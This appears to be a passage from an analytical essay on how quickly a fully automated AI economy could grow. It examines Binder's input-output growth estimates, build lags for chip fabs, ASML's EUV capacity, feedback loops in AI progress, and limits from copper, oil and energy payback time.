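where *r* is the Von Neumann rate and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last row of the table corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.1 and an *η* of about 1.5. Published estimates of *η* mostly lie between 1 and 2. Setting it to 2 would lower the rate at emergency running from 0.32 to about 0.25, for a doubling time of nearly three years. So the uncertainty about saving is as important as most of the engineering assumptions.

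Binder suspects that actual saving would be higher than the model predicts, because companies and countries compete. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Trammell and Korinek, however, note that a higher interest rate can raise or lower saving, and that much depends on who owns the capital. In several models, most of it belongs to retired people, who have less reason to reinvest. In his magazine article, Binder uses a simpler case in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months.

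In Binder's calculation, most of an automated economy's output is machinery, metal and buildings, which other factories buy. This addresses an objection from one reader of the series, who doubted that there could be enough customers and asked who would buy a new car every other day. The economy could grow without people wanting a thousand times as many cars, as long as they wanted the growth or at least allowed it.

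Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The growth rate can't be used to estimate that likelihood, because it is calculated from production methods and assumes that owners reinvest. Binder argues separately, on political grounds, that some country would permit the robots because doing so would make it so much richer than its neighbours. This may well be right, but it has no support from input-output tables.

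### Better methods without new technology

The rates so far are for factories that keep using the methods of 2017, with robots in place of workers. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow with other methods that exist now or existed in the past. He starts from a rate of 0.68 per year, which allows for shorter construction times than today's. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, which corresponds to doubling times of about four to eight months.

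Removing everything a workplace needs only because people work there raises the rate to 0.88. A mine run by robots needs no lunches or payroll department, and its vehicles need no cabs. The largest saving comes from offices. Binder is most confident in this step, and it is the easiest to accept, although he admits that some details are crude, such as his guess at how much legal and accounting work exists to manage human staff.

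Another gain would come from equipment that is cheaper and wears out sooner. A company that borrows at 5% a year has good reason to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so the machine's output will hardly matter for most of its life. It would be better to build a flimsier machine now and use the savings to build something else. The principle is sound, but it is uncertain how far engineers can take it, since foundations must still bear loads and furnaces must withstand heat. Binder's upper limits for each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

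Cheap labour would also lead factories to use more workers and less machinery. Binder puts the cost of robots and computing at about 8% of the human wages they replace. He estimates the effect from studies of how manufacturers respond to small wage changes, but cautions against taking the results too seriously because the price change here is enormous. Combining these steps with better management brings the rate to 1.28, or 1.41 if all of Claude's limits are achievable.

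Old production methods offer more direct evidence that industry can run with less capital. If labour is treated as free, the Von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machines. An old steel mill with many workers and modest equipment would suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern mill does. Binder therefore lets each industry choose the cheapest method from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, but an industry that picks a year must take all of that year's inputs.

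Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors across the decades, and some comparisons are much more reliable than others. A ton of aluminium or a kilowatt-hour of electricity is about the same thing in 1947 and 2017. Using only the most reliable comparisons, and removing offices and other things for people, gives a rate of 1.12. Adding goods that have changed over time, better management and shorter-lived equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. Some of the added goods are machines that Binder compares by inflation-adjusted value, which is a poor guide to whether an old machine can do a new machine's job. The lower half of his range is therefore much better supported than the upper half. He also has not recalculated how these methods would affect mining and energy use.

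The data for robots and computing always come from the 2017 tables, since nobody made them in 1947. Methods from 1947 could therefore speed up production of the steel for a chip factory, but not production of the chips.

A reader with an engineering background proposed making the machinery smaller. Many processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so a small self-copying workshop might double in about five weeks and later build full-sized equipment. The reader noted that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule. Binder's estimates do not depend on smaller machinery.

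### Other estimates of about a year

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots could double at first, with today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Their two rough calculations each give a doubling time of about a year.

One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of about two years. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because it treats new capital as idle until the doubling is complete. If new machines start producing at once, the one-good formula gives 1.4 years, or 1.8 years with 10% depreciation. Davidson and Hadshar then consider the wages that factories pay and the time needed to build new ones, but expect running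 factories around the clock to make up for both. They also think AI could make the same capital two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate to a year or less. Binder's first calculation reaches a similar figure without assuming any such gain in productivity.

The other calculation starts from the pay of an American manual worker, about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot maker can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. For the number of robots to double every year, new factories would have to be built at the same pace, and the maker would have only about a year to recover the cost of each one. Building the factories in weeks would add to that cost. These corrections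 lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one.

This calculation is the weaker of the two, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. A worker's pay reflects how scarce labour is, and millions of robots would make it less scarce. Pay is also a poor guide to how much steel and machinery the next robot will need. Their appendix describes the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years", which summarises such rough evidence better than a single year.

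Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robot makers gain experience. They estimate from falling costs in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so such a pace is physically possible for a complex object. But a robot economy would also have to copy its chip factories and power stations, whereas a rat needs only food that nature provides.

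Much earlier, in 2001, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reached a similar doubling time by adding machine workers to a standard model of economic growth. When computers become cheap enough to do people's jobs, growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs because customers prefer a human, the doubling time might be 27 months. Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect these results. Raising the shares of output that go to labour, computers and other capital by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months.

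Hanson's result depends on falling computer prices. After automation, his growth rate with the main set of figures is

*g* = (*a* + 0.27*p*)/0.23,

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. He sets *a* at 0.01 a year and has prices halve every two years, so *p* is 0.35 and *g* is 0.45. If computer prices stopped falling, *g* would be 0.04 and the economy would take 16 years to double, even with all labour automated. His model also leaves out depreciation and construction time, so it makes some things easier than Binder's does.

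Doubling all of an economy's machines, buildings and computers doubles output in Binder's model but raises it by only about 70% in Hanson's, because something else in production, such as land, is limited. Without technological progress, growth therefore fades in Hanson's model but continues in Binder's. Trammell and Korinek examine a similar case in which land receives 5% of income and cannot grow. The long-run growth rate is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20% a year. That is very fast by historical standards but much slower than doubling every year.

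Because of these differences, the agreement on roughly a year is weaker support than it first appears. Hanson's figure provides little evidence about growth with fixed technology. Davidson and Hadshar ask nearly the same question as Binder, but they used data from the same government agency and credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method. The strongest evidence for the estimate of roughly a year is the input-output calculation itself.

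### What the calculation assumes

Full automation is Binder's largest assumption, but it doesn't have to include doctors or babysitters. An economy can grow at the maximum rate if machines can do all the work in mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation. Even in those industries, he thinks a few remaining human tasks would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. If people kept 1% to 5% of most jobs, as Timothy B. Lee guesses, the economy would have between four and seven years of fast growth.

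The argument works less well if the remaining tasks need rare skills. A former delivery driver cannot quickly take over the maintenance of a lithography machine. In a paper on AI and growth, Aghion and Jones warn that growth may depend more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what an economy does well. Chipmaking may be an example. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people is likely to limit AI chip production over the next decade. Full automation would remove that limit, but if these experts are among the last workers AI can replace, the limit would last well into the period of rapid growth.

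Binder also assumes that new plants will resemble the average existing one. In some ways this makes his estimate too low. The best tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50% more from their inputs than the average plant, and new plants could copy them, though Binder thinks that better management and similar improvements would close only about a third of the gap. The assumption may also make his estimate too high, because he values existing capital at its depreciated value. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still stamp as many parts as a new one, but a growing economy has to build new presses at full cost. The more productive old equipment remains as it loses value, the more capital a new plant needs compared with the figure in the tables.

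Leaving out trade means assuming that American industry could make the machines and chips it now imports. The tables count imports, since they record the goods an industry uses wherever they were made. But the calculation assigns each imported good the inputs and capital of similar American products, as if an American factory could make a Dutch EUV lithography machine with the same mix of inputs and capital as other machinery.

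The check on other countries does not remove this difficulty, since they all import machines too, and Binder treats their imports in the same way. The assumption may be too optimistic. Germany and Japan, which make many of the machines other countries buy, have rates of 0.39 and 0.50, both below the American rate. This is weak evidence, because countries measure their capital differently. If making advanced machines does take more capital than the American data imply, an isolated United States would grow more slowly than Binder calculates. The assumption is safer for the world as a whole, which already makes all its own machines.

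Putting different products in one sector can also hide a bottleneck. In the two-good example, a unit of steel takes 0.5 machines. Suppose this is an average over ordinary steel, which goes into household goods, and a special alloy that takes two machines per unit. If machine makers need only the alloy, the true growth rate without depreciation is 0.5, although the table implies 0.8. Binder finds that more detailed tables give higher rates for the United States, but listing a particular product separately could still lower the rate.

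Chips are the most worrying case. The capital data cover only broad industries, so they give a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the computer and electronics industry, which includes plants that mostly assemble parts and need far less. The tables also combine the most advanced processors with simple chips for cars and appliances, and they describe 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines for mass production.

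One reader suspected that chip production would hold back the whole economy. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even with pessimistic cost estimates, and that if chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he wrote that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector". The reader doubted that more spending could quickly expand such a complicated industry, and thought a shortage might appear at the fourth doubling even if it did not appear at the first. Another reader pointed out that a shortage might affect only the most advanced chips, since factories for older kinds need no EUV machines and should be much easier to multiply.

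## Chip factories and the time they take to build

The *build lag* is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. It slows growth even in an economy that has every input it needs, and chip factories have some of the longest build lags in manufacturing. Binder thinks an automated economy can make up for these lags by expanding production in the chip industry. But the economy has to build the additional factories out of what it produces now, and it will be much larger by the time they open. The faster it grows, the larger the share of its current output it has to commit to them.

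### How a lag slows growth

Take again an economy with one kind of machine, where each machine makes *A* others a year, nothing wears out and the economy reinvests everything. Suppose that a new machine now takes *L* years to start work. The machines starting work today come from the output of *L* years ago, when there were fewer machines to make them. If the stock grows at rate *g*, it has since multiplied by *e* to the power *gL*, so

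*g* = *A* × *e*^(−*gL*).

If each machine makes three machines a year (*A* = 3) and there is no lag, the growth rate *g* is 3 per year and the economy doubles in 0.23 years, or 12 weeks. With a two-year lag, *g* falls to 0.72 and doubling takes 0.97 years. The machines arriving now were started two years ago, when an economy growing at that rate had only 24% as many machines. Each of those made three a year, so the new machines add 72% of the current stock a year, which matches the growth rate.

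| Build lag | Doubling time if *A* is 3 | Doubling time if *A* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 years | 0.12 years |
| 6 months | 0.48 years | 0.33 years |
| 1 year | 0.66 years | 0.48 years |
| 2 years | 0.97 years | 0.74 years |

Doubling the productivity of machines would halve the economy's doubling time if new machines started work immediately, but shortens it by less than a quarter if there is a two-year lag before they start. This is because a faster-growing economy was smaller, relative to its current size, when it made the machines that are now starting work. To halve the doubling time despite the two-year lag, each machine would have to make 25 others a year instead of three.

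In general, raising *A* by 1% raises *g* by 1/(1 + *gL*) per cent, while cutting the lag *L* by 1% raises *g* by *gL*/(1 + *gL*) per cent. Cutting the lag has the larger effect once *gL* is above 1, meaning that the economy grows more than 2.7-fold during the wait for new capital.

The equation treats all the resources as committed on the first day. Builders use materials gradually, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the effective lag as about half the construction time. In a six-month project, the first materials are tied up for six months and the last for almost no time. By this rule, a fab that takes four years to build has an effective lag of about two years. The rule is rough for fabs, because their most expensive contents are machines that arrive late but took months to build elsewhere.

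### Lags in a whole economy

Binder applies separate lags to structures, which make up about half of the capital in his calculation, and to equipment. With emergency running hours and no lags, the economy grows at 0.79 per year. If equipment takes about five weeks to start producing and structures take six months, the rate falls to 0.66. It falls to 0.59 if structures take a year and to 0.48 if they take two years. The longest of these lags lengthens the doubling time only from 10 or 11 months to 17. The effect is milder than in the one-machine example because the economy was already growing more slowly and because about half of its capital is equipment, which has the shorter lag.

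Binder's main estimate allows one month for equipment and six months for structures. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, which would make the effective lag two to three months. Six months is therefore a cautious estimate for an ordinary factory but a short one for a fab.

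In the third part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own lag. He assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and paperwork and speeds up physical work to the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. For fabs and some other plants, he adds time for commissioning after the building is finished. This method gives 0.68 per year, close to the 0.63 he gets from the simple division into structures and equipment, so the result depends little on how he divides up the lags.

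Lags reduce growth more as production methods improve. Workplaces designed to run without people raise Binder's growth rate by 46% if there are no lags (from 0.79 to 1.15), but by only 29% if there are lags (from 0.68 to 0.88).

Long fab construction times need not slow a whole economy's growth by much if chips are a small part of its total capital, as they are in Binder's calculation. In an economy growing at 0.59 per year, a two-year effective lag means building fabs for an economy 3.3 times the current size, so chip capacity takes 3.3 times as much investment as it would if fabs started producing at once. The lag could slow the AI sector more, since fabs and their equipment make up much more of its capital.

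### Building and equipping a fab

In a LessWrong post on how far AI could speed up chipmaking, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Concrete alone needs about a month to reach full strength. The building must contain a *cleanroom*, where each cubic foot of air holds at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger. Crews cannot install the machines, which account for most of the cost, until the structure is complete.

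EUV lithography machines are the hardest to replace. They use lasers to turn molten tin into ultraviolet light, and one missing component can stop final assembly (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling a machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

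Customers wait longer than that, more than a year from order to delivery, according to Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. Some of this is time in a queue, which Binder leaves out of his lags because it reflects a shortage of capacity more than how long the work takes. Leaving it out is right for an economy that has already built enough capacity. Until then, a longer queue means that ASML has to expand, and expanding has its own build lag. ASML has started work on a second campus in the Netherlands, but expects to finish only the first phase in 2029.

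The machines' optics come from the German company Zeiss. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that Zeiss and other suppliers were not the limiting factor, as reported in Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). But the Samsung engineer lists specialised suppliers among the reasons ASML cannot grow quickly. Both may be right, because Fouquet was talking about planned growth of around 30% a year, and the same suppliers might not be able to support a doubling.

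A fab also needs many machines that do not use EUV. Of the 121 lithography systems ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026, only 17 were EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Most of the others use longer wavelengths to print coarser layers. Other companies make the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects each layer, and chemical companies must supply gases, solvents and light-sensitive coatings for as long as the fab runs. Many of these industries could probably expand more easily than EUV production, but a fab needs all of them.

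Memory factories have to expand alongside processor fabs. Heise's *Lithography systems* reports that memory makers now need EUV machines too and use them for a growing number of layers. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Making another AI processor therefore takes EUV capacity for both the processor and the memory beside it.

Packaging lines have to produce more units and do more work on each one. TSMC's current CoWoS packages can be 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure. By 2028 it aims to reach 14 times that area, with room for about ten large processor chips and twenty memory stacks, according to Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). Each package sits on a *substrate*, a layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. In TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment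 Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026), the chairman of Unimicron, a substrate maker, describes severe capacity shortages. Small and medium-sized Japanese companies supply important tools and materials for substrates, and they may be less able than TSMC to finance a rapid expansion.

### Learning to make chips that work

A new fab usually makes many defective chips at first. The share of chips that work is called the *yield*. Engineers raise it by processing wafers, looking for defects, adjusting the machines and trying again. The Samsung engineer writes that raising the yield has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge.

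Yield is hard to predict because a wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect one another. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day, and sensors may miss the signal that would explain them. An engineer who works on this problem expects AI to find causes and choose better settings much faster than people do. But it would still need data from real wafers, because no existing simulation can replace that data.

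By Binder's figures, an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to pass through a fab. Engineers could therefore complete only four full rounds of testing a year if each round had to wait for the last. But they can test many settings at once and inspect unfinished wafers, so AI could learn more from each round by planning it better. Binder assumes that AI would also cut the 90 days to about 30. Wafers spend part of that time waiting between machines. Spare machines could shorten the wait, but the fab would need more capital for the same output. A threefold cut is plausible, but nobody has shown that a leading-edge fab can run that fast at full volume.

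A fab that copies an existing process matters more for self-reproduction than one that introduces a new process. The copy can start from settings that already work, so it should reach a good yield sooner than the one to two years the engineer gave. It still needs checks on its own machines and cleanroom, because contamination and small differences between machines can ruin wafers.

New equipment has to pass similar tests before a chipmaker relies on it. Intel now uses High-NA, ASML's newest type of EUV machine, for some layers of a processor it ships to customers. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports yields equal to those of the older EUV machines. Intel qualified those layers on both types of machine. Samsung and TSMC plan to use High-NA in mass production by 2028. Any substitute for EUV lithography that an automated economy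 invented would have to go through the same process before it could add to the supply of chips.

### How fast chipmakers are expanding

In its second-quarter results, published in July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028, with similar increases for its most advanced non-EUV machines. This would bring EUV capacity to about 85 machines a year and then 110. By October, ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more for 2028 because it expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

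At 30% a year, ASML's output of machines would double about every 2.6 years. Production of EUV capacity can grow somewhat faster than output of machines, because each new model processes more wafers. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's managers say that the model it mostly sold in 2025 handles 220 wafers an hour, up from 160. An economy that only copied its existing machines would not get this gain, because it comes from better technology.

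ASML does not always reach its targets. In 2022 it planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026 (Evertiq, *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*). The company may have held back investment when orders looked weaker, so the shortfall is not good evidence of a physical limit.

TSMC has responded to the AI boom by building more fabs at once. It had nearly 20 under construction in September 2026, including 13 in Taiwan, up from the usual four or five. Cliff Hou, a senior manager at TSMC, said the company's demand for equipment rose by 90% between the end of 2025 and July 2026, and that even this expansion was not enough. These figures do not measure growth in chip production, because most of the new fabs were not yet making chips and TSMC may not receive all the equipment it wants. Growth in a chipmaker's newest process can also mislead, because the process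 starts with almost no capacity and can multiply several times while the company's total capacity grows much more slowly.

These plans show that money alone was not enough to double the output of EUV machines every year, because customers were willing to pay for far more chips than the industry could make. But the plans do not show the fastest growth that is physically possible. ASML has to consider whether the AI boom will last, since a new factory could stand half empty if it ends, and it has struggled to find enough workers in the Netherlands. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, and the risk of building too much might be acceptable in an economy organized to grow as fast as possible.

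### The Samsung engineer's estimate

SEMI, a chip industry trade association, expects capacity for the most advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, this growth rate would be 20% to 30% higher, or between 16.8% and 18.2%. Total chip capacity would grow by 8.4% to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. Adding capable humanoid robots would not change the estimate much.

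At these rates, advanced capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. After three years, it would be only 8% to 11% larger than without the AI. If the engineer's view also holds in the long run, chip production would grow several times more slowly than Binder's automated economy.

However, the estimate covers only the next two to three years. Fabs take two to four years to build, so most fabs that will open in that period are already under construction, and many of their machines are already on order. Even an AI that could greatly speed up construction would have little effect on these fabs. The engineer first asks about the next decade but gives no separate calculation for the later years, when new projects could make a difference.

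The 20% to 30% figure is also not based on a model. The engineer calls it a guess based on personal experience and reading about how long fabs take to build, and applies it equally to advanced chips and to all chips. The engineer is 70% to 80% confident about the present bottlenecks and much less confident about what AI will be able to do. Companies do not publish much of the information needed for a better forecast. The engineer's account of how fabs work deserves more weight than the growth figures because it draws on more than three years of work inside one.

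The post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The quarterly figure is wrong. The engineer may have confused EUV machines with new lithography systems of all kinds, of which ASML (2025) reported 67 and 66 for the second and third quarters of 2025. The yearly figure matches ASML's EUV capacity for 2026, though it sold only about 44 EUV machines in 2025. The difference matters because the engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 to more than 200 machines a year within two years, and 65 a quarter would already be 260 a year.

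ASML's plans suggest that the estimate is too low, even without advanced AI. If advanced capacity rises in proportion to the number of EUV machines, starting at 14% a year, and ASML ships 30% more machines each year, capacity growth would reach 16% in the second year and 18% in the third, the rate the engineer expects AI to achieve. This simple calculation ignores the gain in wafers per hour, which would raise the result, and chipmakers' tendency to use EUV for more layers, which would lower it.

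The engineer argues that robots would add little to leading-edge fabs, which already run almost automatically. People mainly repair and maintain the equipment, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. This argument is persuasive for existing fabs, but growth depends more on building new fabs and making their machines. People still do much of that work, and robots could contribute far more to it if they were reliable enough.

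The remaining argument is that more intelligence cannot speed up some processes, such as curing concrete, testing equipment for slow failures and running wafers. These processes set a minimum build lag, but they do not limit how many fabs an economy can build at once. With enough robots and materials, it could build 200 fabs in the same time as 20. If we use Binder's lag-free rate of 0.79 as *A* in the lag equation and assume all capital takes an effective two years to start work, the economy still doubles in less than two years. Chipmaking probably needs more capital than other industries, which would lower *A*. Halving *A* lengthens the doubling time to about 2.8 years. That would still be much faster than the engineer's estimate, although an economy would need time to reach that rate.

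### Three ways AI could speed up its own progress

The time it takes to build fabs is also central to how suddenly AI could improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, each with a different delay.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Typical delay | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months | Training a new model |
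| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Many months | Introducing the technology and making enough new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years | Building fabs |

The chip technology loop covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A fab can start making a new design within weeks, but the new chips have little effect until there are many of them. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips doubles at the same pace, making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. Developers could benefit sooner by using a larger share of the new chips to train their best models.

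In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the fabs and run them. The additional chips train better AI, which designs better robots. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate this loop last, because it involves physical work throughout the supply chain and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. They expect software to come first, because AI developers can automate their own work and see the results quickly.

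Although chip production has the longest delay, Davidson and colleagues think it is the loop most likely to keep speeding up once AI runs it. They give it about an 80% chance of doing so by itself, compared with about 50% for software and 65% for chip technology. They argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes each doubling faster than the last. Scarcer materials could slow this down, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. These estimates exclude obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

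The 80% is a judgement about whether growth would accelerate. Growth can accelerate and still be slow for a long time if each loop takes years to complete. The lag equation also weakens the argument, because if robots become more productive but fabs take just as long to build, each further improvement raises growth by less. For chip production to keep accelerating strongly, AI would have to shorten construction, installation and testing too. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to try this, for example by inventing quicker ways to build fabs, but they do not estimate how much time it could save.

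Better technology can partly offset the delay in building new fabs by letting existing ones make better chips and more of them. Computing power can then grow for a while without new fabs, but this is not self-reproduction, because the number of fabs has not grown.

### The ten-day payback time for compute

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates a payback time of 0.028 years, or about ten days, for the sector he calls compute. This figure measures something much narrower than the time an economy would need to copy its chips and fabs.

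*The AI Industrial Explosion* defines a sector's payback time as the time its capital takes to produce as much output as is used, directly and indirectly, to replace that capital. The compute sector consists of companies that run data centres, and its output is computing services. Its payback time is ten days, so in that time a group of data centres supplies as much computing as is used to make an equal group, including the computing that runs the robots and AI workers involved. This time is short because making servers and buildings takes relatively little computing.

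Ten days of computing may be enough to direct the work on a new data centre, but its chips still have to spend months in a fab. Similarly, a bakery might need only a day to bake all the bread that builders eat while building a second bakery, but the construction could still take six months.

The calculation includes no build lags. It counts the wear on the fabs that supply the chips, but not the computing needed to build more fabs as demand grows. Binder uses each payback time only to set an upper limit on a sector's growth rate. The limit is about 36 per year for compute and about 13 per year for machine tools, which have a payback time of 0.079 years. The whole economy grows at 1.15 per year in the same calculation, because every sector also depends on the capital of the others.

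Another of Binder's measures is more informative about fabs. For the American semiconductor industry, the energy used to make its buildings and equipment equals the energy used to make about 235 days' worth of the materials and other inputs that pass through them. For primary aluminium, the figure is 38 days. Chipmaking therefore needs far more capital for its throughput than a typical heavy industry. This measure also leaves out construction time, and it averages leading-edge fabs with older and simpler ones. Binder thinks that chips, robots and other complex products could limit growth more than energy or bulk materials do, because their supply chains are longer, but he finds their limits harder to calculate.

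## Energy, ore and other inputs taken from nature

Even an economy that makes every chip, machine and factory it uses has to take ore, fuel and sunlight from nature. Ore and oil are stocks that shrink with use, and producers usually extract the easiest deposits first, so costs depend on how much the economy has already used. Sunlight is a flow, so using it today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. But capturing it takes equipment, and the economy can grow only as fast as that equipment can supply the energy to build more of the same equipment.

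Unlike fuels, metals also last. Most of the oil ever extracted has been burned, but nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the world's capital therefore means mining about as much copper as has been mined so far.

### What harder mining does to growth

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* models worsening deposits by multiplying the capital that mines and wells need, then recalculating the Von Neumann growth rate. The baseline rate is 0.79 per year, with factories running around the clock and no build lags or consumption.

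| What becomes harder to extract | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All extraction | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown because wells hold far more capital than mines. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and other metal mines about 1.5 times. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. In his magazine article, Binder says mining is about 1% of output. Mining's share of the supply chain for new capital is about 4%, which is still small but is a better guide for an economy that mostly builds machines.

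Each column shows the effect of a permanent extra cost, but a growing economy would move through the columns from left to right. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, it would reach ten times its present size in about four years, so the left-hand columns would not describe it for long.

### Copper and its substitutes

An ore's *grade* is the share of metal in the rock. The grade of mined copper ore has fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so a ton of copper now takes about 200 tons of rock. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each ton of copper, and Binder assumes that it also doubles the capital needed. Smelting costs stay the same because mills first bring all ore to a standard concentration.

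*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if the economy doubled in size, the poorest copper ore in use would fall to about 0.37% copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per ton as today. With fivefold growth, the ore would fall to 0.25% and mines would need twice as much capital per ton. With tenfold growth, it would fall to 0.15% and they would need 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is held as atoms inside ordinary silicate rock rather than in separate mineral grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

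Supplies could run short before mines reach that point. People have extracted about 800 million tons of copper. Ten times today's capital stock, built in the same way, would contain about 8 billion tons, so mines would have to produce another 7.2 billion. Binder cites estimates that 5 to 6 billion tons remain, including undiscovered deposits. An economy that large would therefore need to use less copper in each machine.

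Aluminium can replace copper in many uses. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Binder describes aluminium motors and transformers as about 1.3 times larger and heavier than copper ones, though one reader objected that they are larger but usually lighter. The extra bulk would be acceptable in most industrial equipment but more awkward in a robot's arm. The main drawback is energy use, since smelting a ton of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity.

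Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium, for example, helps strong magnets work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so a large increase in magnet production would require mines to process 50 to 100 tons of material for each ton of dysprosium and discard or store most of the rest. Magnets without rare earths exist, but common ferrite magnets have about a tenth of the magnetic energy for their size. Binder thinks the capital needed per ton of dysprosium could rise sevenfold in an economy ten times today's size.

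### Why oil runs short first

The world has used about half of its recoverable oil, and about 1.5 trillion barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during the buildup. Reaching five times today's capital would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, more than remains. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal could last much longer.

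One reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. The reader also noted that smelters and power stations mostly burn fuels other than oil, so Binder may have attributed too much oil use to building capital. Binder replied that the limit applies only to today's production methods and that many substitutes exist. Climate damage is the stronger reason to stop using fossil fuels, since an economy with enough coal for many doublings would do great harm by burning it.

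### Energy payback time

*Energy payback time* is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is then ten days. A hundred such panels produce 1,000 MJ a day, enough to make ten more. Even if panels needed no other inputs and all the energy went into making new ones, their number could grow by only about 10% a day, doubling in about seven days. The upper limit on the growth rate is 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, as it is for other capital.

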